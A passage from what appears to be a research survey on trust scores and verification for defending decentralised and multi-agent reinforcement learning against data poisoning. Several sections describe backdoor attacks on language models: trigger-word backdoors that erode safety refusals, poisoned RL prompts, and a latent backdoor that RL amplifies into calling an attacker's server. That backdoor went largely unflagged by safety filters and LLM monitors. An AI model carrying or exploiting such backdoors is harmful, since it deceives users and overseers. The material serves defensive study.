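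Blagoev and colleagues also tried having each model judge the answers it received. The models ended up accepting every answer, because training rewarded them for solving problems but not for detecting poisoned ones. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a defence, for example by adding text that causes the judging model to accept a poisoned answer.

Scoring peers by how often they are right could strengthen a poisoning attack. Zhang and colleagues multiply the advantage of a peer's answer by the ratio of the peer's average reward to the learner's own. This is sensible among honest models of unequal ability, but an attacker whose answers are always correct would get extra weight. Their method also gives less weight to answers that are improbable under the learner's model, which might offset some of the attacker's gain.

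### Checking that the agreed model wrote the answer

If all nodes are supposed to use the same model, a defender can ask for evidence that they did. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTELLECT-2* while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone could contribute a computer to generate completions, but the trainer and validators were trusted, so the system had only one learner and many untrusted sources of data.

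Each contributor sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its text. A validator ran the agreed model over the same text and compared the results. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The validators also looked for suspicious patterns in the token probabilities and checked that contributors had answered their assigned prompts, so an attacker could not choose its own prompts, as the arithmetic attack requires. A contributor whose file failed was penalised and removed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a training platform that also uses fingerprints to check answers from anonymous nodes.

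Fingerprints show that a text and a set of internal values belong together, but not that the model wrote the text, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out. An attacker could write "All hail to the thief" by hand, run the agreed model over it and submit a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by fixing the randomness. A language model gives every possible token a score, adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total. If the node and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token. Suppose the scores for "4" and "5" are 6 and 3, and the noise is 0.4 and 1.2. The totals are 6.4 and 4.2, so the model should write "4". If a node submits "5", its token is 2.2 below the highest total, even though "5" would pass the top-50 check.

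Different hardware produces slightly different scores, so even honest nodes don't match perfectly, though more than 98 per cent of tokens matched in the tests. Karvonen and colleagues average over many tokens, and they could reliably detect a model running at reduced numerical precision within 300 tokens. They did not test poisoned answers, and averaging might hide one altered digit in a long solution. *EigenAI* (2026) instead fixes the type of hardware and the software, so that a verifier can repeat the computation and get exactly the same output. Blagoev and colleagues expect exact repetition with a public seed to expose any altered completion. It should also stop the length attack if the node cannot choose the seed, because the attacker could no longer pick the longest of 80 answers.

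None of this helps if an untrusted node holds part of the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a small Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker one of the middle ones. The attack poisons the model rather than the data, and the training used example answers rather than GRPO. The attacker prepared a backdoored version of its stage in advance and added a tenth of the difference every 25 iterations. With the trigger word in the prompt, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 80 to 6 per cent. Further safety training removed a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once, but the gradually added one still worked on about 60 per cent of these requests.

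### Backdoors that clean rewards strengthen

Verification also does not help if the agreed model already contains a backdoor, because the poisoned answers would really come from that model. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the prompts used for reinforcement learning. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small number of poisoned prompts containing a trigger cause training to reward harmful answers and penalise refusals.

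*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor even if the prompts and reward function are clean. The attacker poisons an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from example conversations. In the poisoned examples, the model sends the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply. After this stage, the models called the server in at most 0.2 per cent of cases, so a test would probably have missed the backdoor.

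Because the server returns correct answers, GRPO reinforces calls to it. In a group of four answers where only the one that used the server is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73. Qwen3-8B's call rate stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100 per cent by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's call rate reached about 98 per cent. On unfamiliar questions, the two models' rates were about 20 and 13 per cent. In one run, Qwen's accuracy on its training tasks rose from 44 to 97 per cent as it learned to call the server, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have thought the training was very successful.

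The server can also attach unwanted text to its correct answers, which the model learns in the same way as the phrase in *Hail to the Thief*. When the server attached insecure code, the share of insecure programs that Qwen wrote without calling the server rose from 6 to 72 per cent. The share stayed at 2 per cent in a model without the earlier poison. An attempt to make Claude Haiku 4.5 promote a brand of 3D printer failed because the model identified the text as advertising and refused to copy it.

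These experiments used single models, not nodes that share answers. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the model had internet access during training and the server knew the correct answer to every training and test question. The backdoor also has to be strong enough at the start. When Lai and colleagues used less poison in the earlier stage, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify the backdoor.

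Existing monitoring tools still did badly. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, none of which were calls to the server. A language model told to look for unauthorised external requests flagged 22 answers, only one of which was a real call.

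## How a trust score is computed and used to weight data

Unlike the two checks on shared completions, most trust scores can take values between 0 and 1, and many accumulate evidence over time. Trust scores differ from one another in what they rate, what evidence they use and how the learner applies the result.

A trust score for a source, unlike one for a single record or message, also covers data from that source that nobody has checked yet. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) rates individual memories that language-model agents share. A memory gains 0.03 trust when a task succeeds and loses 0.05 when one fails, so these changes alone raise its trust overall only if more than 62.5 per cent of the tasks succeed. Ratings of individual messages can also be combined into a score for the sender. In *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024),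 each agent observes a noisy trust value for every transmission from a neighbour and combines these values over time.

Besides weighting or dropping contributions, the learner can use the score to decide who may contribute. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one score in federated learning without a central server to help select participants, to weight their updates, and to set how much each node's vote counts on whether to accept a new model.

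### Confidence, robust aggregation and identity

A trust score differs from the confidence that an agent reports in its own output. It should use evidence that the source does not control, because an attacker can claim 95 per cent confidence in a false value. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system that ranks agents by self-reported confidence cannot tell real certainty from invented certainty, and that later agents may treat the reported confidence as independent confirmation.

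Robust aggregation, such as taking the median of all updates, limits the effect of extreme updates but doesn't rate agents over time, so it treats an agent that has sent bad updates for 50 rounds the same as a newcomer.

Cryptographic keys can show that two updates came from the same node, which makes it possible to keep a history, but they can't show that either update is honest. In the system of Jia and colleagues, each node has a pair of keys and derives its identifier from the public one. A node with a bad score can generate new keys and start again, so the system makes new identities wait 100 cycles before they may coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes. Sporas, an older reputation system that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes, starts newcomers at the lowest possible reputation so that nobody gains by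 changing identity.

### Counting good and bad acts

The best-known formula comes from online commerce. eBay added up positive and negative ratings, so a seller with 100 good and 20 bad ratings would have the same total as one with 80 good ratings and no bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, instead estimate the probability that a seller's next act will be good:

trust = α / (α + β)

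Here α is the number of good acts plus 1, and β is the number of bad acts plus 1. A source with no history gets 0.5, and one with seven good acts and one bad act gets 8/10 = 0.8. (Some authors use α and β for the raw counts and write the same score as (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), as in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026).)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the counts. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, but the score does not reflect this, so a newcomer and a node with 100 good and 100 bad acts both score 0.5. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute an uncertainty, 1/(α + β), which is 0.5 for a newcomer, and keep nodes out of sensitive operations while it is above 0.1.

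For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats small samples more cautiously by using the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate. Seven successes out of eight give 0.53, compared with a Beta score of 0.80, and 70 out of 80 give 0.78, compared with 0.87. It also keeps a separate score for each field, so an agent that has earned trust in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine.

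Sources can change, so many systems give old evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding new ones. With the factor of 0.95 per round that Jia and colleagues use, the score of a node with a long perfect record falls below 0.5 after 14 bad rounds. Without forgetting, a node with 200 good rounds would need more than 200 bad ones to fall below 0.5. Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025), in *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, also reduce α after confirmed malicious behaviour, which makes trust harder to gain than to lose.

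Trust scores depend on someone judging each act correctly. In the system of Jia and colleagues, at least three other nodes test whether an update improves accuracy on a public benchmark, and the majority decides whether the update counts as good. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) includes a model in which α counts how often a source's advice agreed with majority opinion. If the judges are participants themselves, the system also needs a way to determine how far to trust them. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to ratings from agents with a poor reputation. EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, computes everyone's trust from the whole network of ratings and uses a set of peers trusted from the start to break up groups of malicious peers.

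### Agreement with other contributors

A source can also lose trust by differing from its peers. Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, study agents that have to settle on a common value. Each agent measures how far a neighbour's value xⱼ is from the median of all its neighbours' values, and adds this to a running total:

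new Lⱼ = λ · old Lⱼ + |xⱼ − median|

The forgetting factor λ is below 1. If the agents exchange lists of numbers, they take the median of each entry and use the largest difference. Neighbour j's weight is max(0, −ηLⱼ − τ), where Lⱼ is its total, η sets how strict the agent is, and the agent chooses τ so that the weights add up to 1. If η is 1, three neighbours have a total of 0 and a fourth has a total of 0.2, the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If the fourth neighbour's total is 1/3 or more, its weight is exactly zero.

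The running total makes small, persistent deviations easier to detect. With λ = 0.9, a constant deviation accumulates to ten times its size, so the fourth neighbour eventually loses all influence if it stays more than about 0.033 away from the others. Without the running total, it would have to be at least 0.33 away.

The method requires that most of each honest agent's neighbours are honest and that honest agents end up with the same value. For a related consensus problem, *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (Ramos, Silvestre and Silvestre, 2021) proves that a regular agent never identifies a neighbour as attacked when it is not. That guarantee does not carry over to agents with different rewards or surroundings, whose values may differ for good reason even without an attack.

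### Agreement with a trusted reference

Comparison with peers fails if most of them are malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid this problem by giving the server its own reference. The server collects a small clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples, and computes its own update g₀ from it in every round. The trust score of an agent's update gᵢ is

trust = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

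The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and then takes the average weighted by trust. In this example, the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0):

| | Update | Trust | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
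| Honest agent 2 | (6, −8) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Attacker | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

A plain average would be about (−1.07, −2.47), moving the first parameter in the wrong direction. The weighted average is about (0.71, 0). The attacker could earn some trust with an update that points partly in the right direction, but rescaling prevents the attacker from offsetting a low score with a very large update.

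FLTrust scores each update without using the sender's history. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that any number of malicious agents can do. The proof assumes that the clean dataset and every agent's data come from the same distribution, and the limit is tighter if the clean dataset is larger. In their experiments with classifiers, the method worked as long as the clean data was similar enough to the overall training data. That similarity would be harder to maintain in multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the right update depends on the current policies of all the agents. The server would probably have to keep collecting new data from trusted play.

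### Performance and anomalies

A server with its own copy of the task can test the policies it receives. The credit score that Ma and colleagues propose for federated reinforcement learning is each policy's share of the total average reward:

cᵢ = r̄ᵢ / (r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … + r̄ₙ)

If three policies earn 200 each and a poisoned one earns 20, the poisoned policy gets a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.25. But the formula fails if rewards are negative. If three policies earn −100 each and the poisoned one earns −400, the poisoned policy performs worst but gets a weight of 400/700, or 0.57. The server would have to shift the rewards above zero first. Like other performance tests, this one can miss a backdoor.

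A team's result is weak evidence about any one member. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026) describes a search for good teams in a pool of six poisoned and four honest language-model agents, and finds that teams with similar task scores can contain different numbers of poisoned agents.

Anomaly scores measure how unusual a contribution or an agent's behaviour is, like the drift score in BehaviorGuard. A common way to combine several signs is a logistic function. For agents that help to stabilise a digital currency, *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) uses

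trust = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ − w₄f₄ + b)

where σ is the function from the preference model, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Consistency (f₁) and rationality (f₂) raise trust, while signs of coordination (f₃) and destabilising behaviour (f₄) lower it. A developer can set the weights by training on labelled examples of honest and malicious agents. The score will then recognise attacks that resemble the examples, but may also penalise honest agents that behave unusually.

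### Scores that a program learns

A program can also learn when to raise or lower trust. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trains a server to do this by reinforcement learning. For each participant's update, the server measures how well its direction matches the global model, how far its size is from the median, and how it changes accuracy on a small validation set. It combines these signals over time into a belief about whether the participant is malicious. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-function, then chooses whether to increase, reduce or hold each participant's trust. Palit gives this rule for the trust score, here with the default settings:

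new trust = old trust × (1 − 0.3A + 0.2C)

A is the anomaly score and C is the quality of the contribution. If A is 1 and C is 0, trust falls from 1 to 0.24 in four rounds. If A then changes to 0 and C to 1, trust takes eight rounds to recover.

The network earns reward for the model's accuracy and for correctly penalising malicious participants. It loses reward for successful attacks and for needlessly lowering honest participants' trust scores. Whoever trains it must therefore know which participants are malicious. This is easy in a simulation but not in a live system.

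The server uses reinforcement learning, but the system protects image classifiers, not reinforcement learners. In Palit's tests, the classifier reached 61 per cent accuracy, compared with near 16 per cent with simpler controllers. However, the attackers' backdoor still worked about 41 per cent of the time, and the system was barely better than chance at distinguishing malicious participants from honest ones.

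*FedMHAR* (Dey, Sen and Mallick, 2026) uses a similar idea for classifiers that recognise physical activities from wearable sensors. A PPO policy on the server produces a Beta distribution for each participant's weight. Here the distribution expresses uncertainty about the best weight rather than a count of acts. The server combines the policy's output with a rule that favours high recent accuracy, smooths the result over several rounds and enforces a minimum weight. The method is designed to handle differences between honest participants, so it includes no attackers. Participants report their own accuracy, so a dishonest one could invent it.

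In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), the agents use reinforcement learning to learn when to switch their trust in each neighbour on or off. In an example with nine agents, one unreliable agent spreads a false value to all the others unless its neighbours learn to ignore it. This method protects the messages the agents exchange to reach agreement, but not their training data.

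### Weighting a poisoned pool

Suppose several agents pool their records of two actions. Action A has a true average value of 10 and action B has 9.5. An attacker supplies a fifth of the records for A, and these understate its value by 5. The average for A falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, to 9.0, so A looks worse than B.

If the poisoned records have weight w and the honest ones have weight v, the error is

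error = 5 · 0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8v)

| Weight of poisoned records | Weight of honest records | Error | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 9.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Giving the poisoned records a weight of 0.25 puts A ahead of B again. Any weight below about 0.44 would do the same, so the trust score can be fairly rough.

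Using a Beta score directly as a weight may still give unreliable nodes too much influence. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, honest nodes ended up with scores above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Weights of 0.85 and 0.40 would leave an error of 0.53 in the pool, and A would still look slightly worse than B. Squaring both weights would reduce the error to 0.26. For this reason, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) weights messages between language-model agents by the square of each agent's accuracy in a warm-up test, so an agent with 80 per cent accuracy gets a weight of 0.64.

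If the defence reduces the weight of all records by the same factor, nothing changes, because only the ratio of the weights matters. If it reduces the weight of the honest records instead of the poisoned ones, the error grows to 2.5, much worse than with no defence.

The defence can also do harm when there is no attacker. Suppose the low values are true and come from cars that drive on ice, where A is worth 5 less, while B is worth 9.5 everywhere. The true average for A across all the cars is now 9.0, so B is the better choice for a shared policy. But giving the cars on ice a weight of 0.25 raises the estimate for A to 9.71, so the agents choose A.

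### Exclusion or gradual weights

Excluding sources below a trust threshold removes their influence completely, but the threshold is hard to choose. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) blocks language-model agents from writing to a shared memory if their trust is below 0.3. Each agent starts at 1.0. The largest penalty is 0.03, and it shrinks as the agent's history grows, so blocking an agent takes about 27 such penalties in a row.

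Padia and colleagues classify a node as malicious if its score is below 0.45, just under the neutral value of 0.5. If every act counted as 1, a single bad act would take a newcomer to 0.33 and exclude it at once. (They explain that a threshold below 0.5 reduces missed attackers at the cost of more false alarms, but lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.)

If no suitable threshold is known in advance, an agent can compare its neighbours with the one it trusts most, as in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)*. This works in that paper's setting because every honest agent has at least one honest neighbour, and honest neighbours all have the same expected trust, which is higher than that of malicious ones.

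Jia and colleagues prefer gradual weights because honest newcomers keep some influence while evidence accumulates. But attackers also keep some influence, and can offset their lower weight by exaggerating more. In the pool, an attacker with a weight of 0.25 could restore the error of 1.0 by understating the value by 17 instead of 5. Gradual weights therefore work best with a limit on the size of each contribution, like the rescaling in FLTrust. Huang and colleagues combine gradual weighting with full exclusion, using weights that fall gradually and then reach exactly zero.

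The rarer attackers are, the larger the share of excluded agents that are honest. Suppose a test excludes 90 per cent of malicious agents and 10 per cent of honest ones. If 5 agents in 100 are malicious, it will exclude on average 4.5 malicious agents and 9.5 honest ones, so about two thirds of the excluded agents will be honest.

If the flagged honest agents are a random sample, losing a tenth of the honest data increases the margin of error by only about 5 per cent. The harm is much greater if the flagged agents are the ones with unusual experience, like the cars on ice. Exclusion can also be hard to reverse, because an excluded source may have no way to produce new evidence in its favour. When Padia and colleagues select nodes to validate transactions, they draw a random value from each node's Beta distribution and choose the nodes with the highest values, so a node with little history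 can still be chosen occasionally. Dey and colleagues also keep every participant involved, by setting a minimum weight.

### True records from strategic participants

Whether a trust score can detect regenerated data depends on the evidence used to compute it. The three saboteurs in the stag hunt always hunt hare, and their records are accurate, so their Beta scores will approach 1 if each accurate record counts as a good act.

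Comparing players with one another could expose the saboteurs early on, while the eight honest players still hunt stag. Once the honest players switch to hare, the saboteurs no longer stand out. An anomaly score based on a player's own past would reveal a saboteur that used to hunt stag, but not one that has hunted hare from the start. Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker, which stays close to its default policy, would also be hard to catch this way.

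A trusted reference that holds only the true payoffs would not help identify saboteurs. A reference update from a group of reliable stag hunters would favour stag, but honest players who had learned from sabotaged hunts would send updates that favour hare. FLTrust would then give little or no trust to both the saboteurs and their victims.

Testing each policy's own reward could even favour the saboteurs, because hunting hare earns more than hunting stag in the sabotaged group. In a group of reliable stag hunters, hunting hare earns 3 and hunting stag earns 4, so the credit score of Ma and colleagues would still give a saboteur three quarters of an honest player's weight.

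Each player's effect on the others is more useful evidence. If the tester removes one saboteur from the original group, seven of an honest player's nine possible partners hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 3.11 on average, more than hare, so the honest players have no reason to switch. If the tester removes an honest player instead, hunting stag earns only 2.67. Palit's validation test similarly measures how each single update changes the shared model's accuracy. In a game, the tester would have to replay the hunts with different groups, and the results would show how much harm a player does but not whether it was intended. The number of groups to test also grows quickly if several saboteurs are harmful only in combination.

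## Tests of trust scores in multi-agent learning

Few researchers have tested trust scores against data poisoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Only two published experiments seem to give sources graded trust weights while an attacker corrupts training, one in federated learning and the other with agents that advise each other as they learn. Most other tests add the attack after training, when policies no longer change, and measure whether agents can ignore bad messages or identify bad peers.

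### The credit score in federated learning

Ma and colleagues tested their credit score against their own attack on training data, in which a corrupted agent learns from false rewards and sends the resulting policy to the server. In every round, the server runs each policy it receives for ten episodes in its own copy of the task. It then weights each policy by that policy's share of the total average reward.

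Suppose three honest policies each score 100 and a poisoned one scores 20. The total is 320, so each honest policy gets a weight of 100/320 = 0.3125 and the poisoned one gets 20/320 = 0.0625. A plain average would give each policy a weight of 0.25, so the credit score cuts the attacker's influence to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

The server needs a clean test environment because it cannot rely on the rewards that agents report, which the attacker falsifies. Many servers in federated learning have no such environment, since the agents hold the experience and keep it private. Testing also takes time, since running ten episodes for each of 100 agents means 1,000 episodes per round, or 200,000 over the 200 rounds in the main experiments.

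The trust score does little to reduce a poisoned policy's influence if that policy is only slightly worse than the others. A policy that scores 90 against three that score 100 gets a weight of 0.23, close to the 0.25 it would get in a plain average. The weights also change if a constant is added to every score. If every policy in the first example received an extra 1,000 in reward per episode, the scores would be 1,100, 1,100, 1,100 and 1,020. The poisoned policy would then get a weight of 0.24, although it would still be 80 points behind. Chance also affects the scores. If a policy's reward has a standard deviation of 60 across episodes, its average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 19.

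Negative rewards cause worse problems. The formula favours the worst policy when all scores are negative, and it can produce meaningless weights when only some are. If two policies score 50 and −40, the total is 10 and the weights are 5 and −4, so the server would multiply the first policy's parameters by five and subtract four times the second's.

Ma and colleagues tested the defence with two agents on several control tasks, using the basic learning algorithm and an attack budget of 1. They compared it with clean training and with an undefended system under attack. The credit score often protected the system and raised its rewards, but they remained significantly lower than in clean training. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, because the defended system learns from only one honest agent, while the clean system learns from two. A comparison with a single honest agent training alone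 would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

The defence was weak on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, which Ma and colleagues describe as a complex environment. The formula may be part of the reason, because this task deducts reward for effort, so a poor policy can score below zero. The basic algorithm has no critic, so the experiment did not cover the attack in which a corrupted agent sends the server a false critic. Test runs would not reveal a bad critic directly, because the critic does not choose the actions.

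### Advice from peers during training

The other direct test, *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), lets agents ask each other for advice. Each agent trains in its own copy of the same task. At every step it shows its current state to its peers, and each peer suggests an action. The agent follows one of these suggestions or its own, then stores the result in its replay buffer with the adviser's identity. A malicious adviser can therefore poison the training with regenerated data, since the records are accurate but some describe actions that the adviser chose.

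An agent follows peer j with probability proportional to exp(vⱼ/τ), where vⱼ is its trust in that peer and the temperature τ controls how much the agent experiments. Suppose an agent has a trust value of 0.5 for itself and for two honest peers, and −0.5 for a malicious one. At a temperature of 1, it follows the malicious peer 11 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it does so less than once in 50,000 choices. The temperature can fall during training, so that agents try every peer early on and become more selective later.

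The trust value combines three signals with equal weight. One is the agent's own Q-value for the suggested action, which rates the advice and ignores who gave it. Another is a running value for each peer, based on what happened when the agent followed that peer's advice. The last is a similar value that all agents compute together and share, like a leaderboard. The agent updates its running value for peer j as follows:

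new vⱼ = 0.01 · old vⱼ + 0.99 · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward from following the advice, and γ is a factor below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Q(s′, a′) is the value of the agent's own next action, and Q(s, a) is the value of what it would have done without the advice. A peer therefore gains trust only if its advice turns out better than the agent's own plan. Unlike the reputations that build up over many rounds, the score depends almost entirely on the latest outcome, which has a weight of 0.99.

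The attack took place in a simulated room where agents earn a reward only when they reach a goal at the edge. One adversarial adviser always told the others to move away from the goal. Most steps give no reward whether the advice is good or bad, so a score based on immediate rewards would not have detected the attack. The Q-values can reveal it because bad advice leads to states further from the goal. The learners came to ignore the adversary and still learned better than an agent training alone.

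Results without an attacker suggest that having advisers matters more than choosing them carefully. On four simulated walking and running tasks with groups of four, agents that trained alone averaged 59.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents that picked suggestions at random averaged 65.0, and agents that used all three trust signals averaged 67.1. Agents that used only the running value for each peer averaged 62.6, less than those that picked at random. In a room of 27 by 27 squares, agents that picked at random scored 69 and agents that used the full trust method scored 58, though both results varied a lot between runs.

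The method is also partly circular, because each agent judges advice with a Q-function learned from experience that the advice helps to produce. Derstroff and colleagues note that an agent could reject an expert early in training because its own Q-function is still poor. In a test without an attacker, two learners had a fixed expert and a fixed, randomly initialised novice as advisers. They learned to avoid the novice, and they stopped relying on the expert once one of them had overtaken it.

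### How much direct evidence there is

These two experiments are the direct evidence on graded trust weights. Blagoev and colleagues applied two checks to shared completions, with mixed results. Their tests would be a third case if accepting or rejecting individual answers counts as trust weighting.

In the tests by Ma and by Derstroff, every agent has its own copy of the task, so no agent's actions affect another's reward. Neither test shows whether trust scores work in a Markov game, where a poisoned policy changes what honest agents experience. No published test seems to use a poisoned multi-agent dataset of the kind Wu and colleagues attack, or a replay buffer that several learners share with an attacker.

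Some studies share part of this set-up but use a different defence or a single learner. In *When to Intervene?*, ten of 30 federated agents attack the training, but the server-side defences combine or filter updates without tracking each agent's reputation. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work by others in which malicious agents give false advice during learning and the defence is differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit the influence of any single input. Neither study tests a trust score that follows an agent over time.

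*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) weights each record in a poisoned dataset by a ratio that compares how common the record is in two sets of data. Its tests corrupt all the main targets by reversing positive rewards, adding noise to states and actions, and shuffling the states that follow each action. However, the tests train only a single agent to imitate recorded behaviour. The corruption is also generic, whereas an attacker in a game would choose each change to make a particular joint policy look best.

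Shared replay can impair learning even without an attacker. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019), agents that learn from a common buffer perform poorly unless they also use a trust region, which limits learning from experience that doesn't fit their current policy. With this limit, sharing gave state-of-the-art results on Atari games. Despite its name, a trust region measures whether experience is relevant, not whether it is accurate, so it could discard accurate records from an agent that behaves differently and keep a false reward attached to an ordinary action.

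Researchers have tested reputation scores more often in supervised federated learning, where participants train models on labelled examples, than in multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) describes schemes that rate each participant across rounds by the size of its updates or their consistency with the shared model. These results are only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning because, unlike a poisoned classifier, a poisoned policy changes the data that participants see next.

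### Learning which neighbours to trust

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung and colleagues tested trust in the messages agents send each other. Their agents sit on a square grid and have to agree on the value 1. Each agent starts with the correct value with a probability between 0.7 and 1, depending on the experiment. In each of 30 rounds, an agent sends its value to its neighbours, then picks a new value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. Faulty agents always send 0.

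Suppose an honest agent has four neighbours, one of which is faulty, and all the other agents hold the value 1. If the honest agent trusts all four neighbours, it picks up the false value with probability 1/5 in each round. Over 30 rounds, it will almost certainly pick up the false value at least once and then pass it on. If it distrusts the faulty neighbour, it can no longer get the false value directly from that neighbour.

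In each round, an agent can switch its trust in one neighbour on or off. It learns when to do so through Q-learning, which updates the Q-value of each action from the rewards that follow. The reward is +1 if the agent and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

Fung and colleagues ran the main tests with 9 and 16 agents, with between a quarter and all of them reliable. They compared agents that learned which neighbours to trust with agents that trusted everyone and with an "oracle" given the identities of the reliable neighbours. With learned trust, a significantly higher share of reliable agents had the correct value than when agents trusted everyone. The improvement persisted when faulty agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents.

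But the agents were often wrong about whom to trust. They distrusted many reliable neighbours and frequently kept their own values. This can work well in such a task, because an agent that ignored everyone would keep its starting value, which is correct at least 70 per cent of the time. The experiments had no baseline of agents that trust nobody. (The agents did not simply ignore everyone, though, since their success hardly depended on how many started with the wrong value.)

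The reward may also have made learning harder. If the experiments used the reward exactly as the paper defines it, an agent next to a faulty neighbour always gets −1, because that neighbour never holds the correct value. These agents most needed to learn distrust, but a constant reward would have given them no feedback to learn it from.

The same neighbours stayed faulty throughout each run of 20,000 training episodes, and the faulty agents were also present in the final evaluation. An agent's decisions depend only on its current trust settings, not on the messages it receives. It therefore learns a fixed routine for one neighbourhood and would not detect a different neighbour failing later. The trust settings filter only messages, so the experiment does not directly test trust weighting on training data.

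### Rating each message

An agent can also check a message against what it already knows. If it has searched a spot and found nothing, it has good reason to doubt a message that the target is there. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a system called ADMAC. A neural network, the reliability estimator, gives each message a weight between 0 and 1, based on the receiver's observation and its memory of earlier steps.

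The agent computes a preference for each action from its own information. Each message adds to these preferences, multiplied by the message's weight, and a higher total makes an action more likely. Suppose an agent's own information adds 1 to "left", an honest message adds 0.5 to "left", and a false message adds 3 to "right". If both messages have a weight of 1, the agent goes left 18 per cent of the time. If the false message's weight is cut to 0.1, this rises to 77 per cent.

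The estimator learns from examples that Yu and colleagues label automatically. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action that the agent would most probably have chosen without interference. A third of the training messages are clean, a third are random, and an optimisation method has altered the rest to mislead the agent.

The policies were trained without any attack and then tested in teams of five on three tasks. In Food Collector, agents tell each other where they have seen food. In Predator Prey, they search a grid for a fixed target. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows only the location of its own treasure, which another agent has to collect. The attacker altered each message with a probability of up to 30 per cent, using random noise or one of three methods that search for harmful changes.

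ADMAC finished the task fastest overall of the four systems tested. One of the others had no defence, and another had trained under attack, which made it more robust but slightly slower when there was no attack. The third, Ablated Message Ensemble, follows the consensus of several random subsets of the messages. It did badly even without an attack, because a consensus ignores information that only one agent has.

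ADMAC has a milder form of the same problem. Its estimator's precision (the share of its positive classifications that were correct) was 0.86 in Food Collector and 0.84 in Predator Prey, but only 0.76 in Treasure Hunt. Messages are harder for the receiver to check when they contain more information that is new to it. A perfect estimator, which is possible only in simulation, would have improved the results further, especially where the real estimator was less accurate.

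These tests cover only attacks on messages after training, and the method depends on clean training. The labels come from the agent's own policy, so if an attacker has poisoned that policy, honest messages that recommend a better action could be labelled unreliable. Adding this estimator to a poisoned team might make the poisoning harder to correct.

### A filter for drone messages

A message filter can also learn what normal communication looks like, without any examples of attacks. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) adds such a filter to three simulated drones that fly in a V formation. The drones first learned their policies with MAPPO under ideal conditions, and the faults affected only the positions they reported to each other afterwards.

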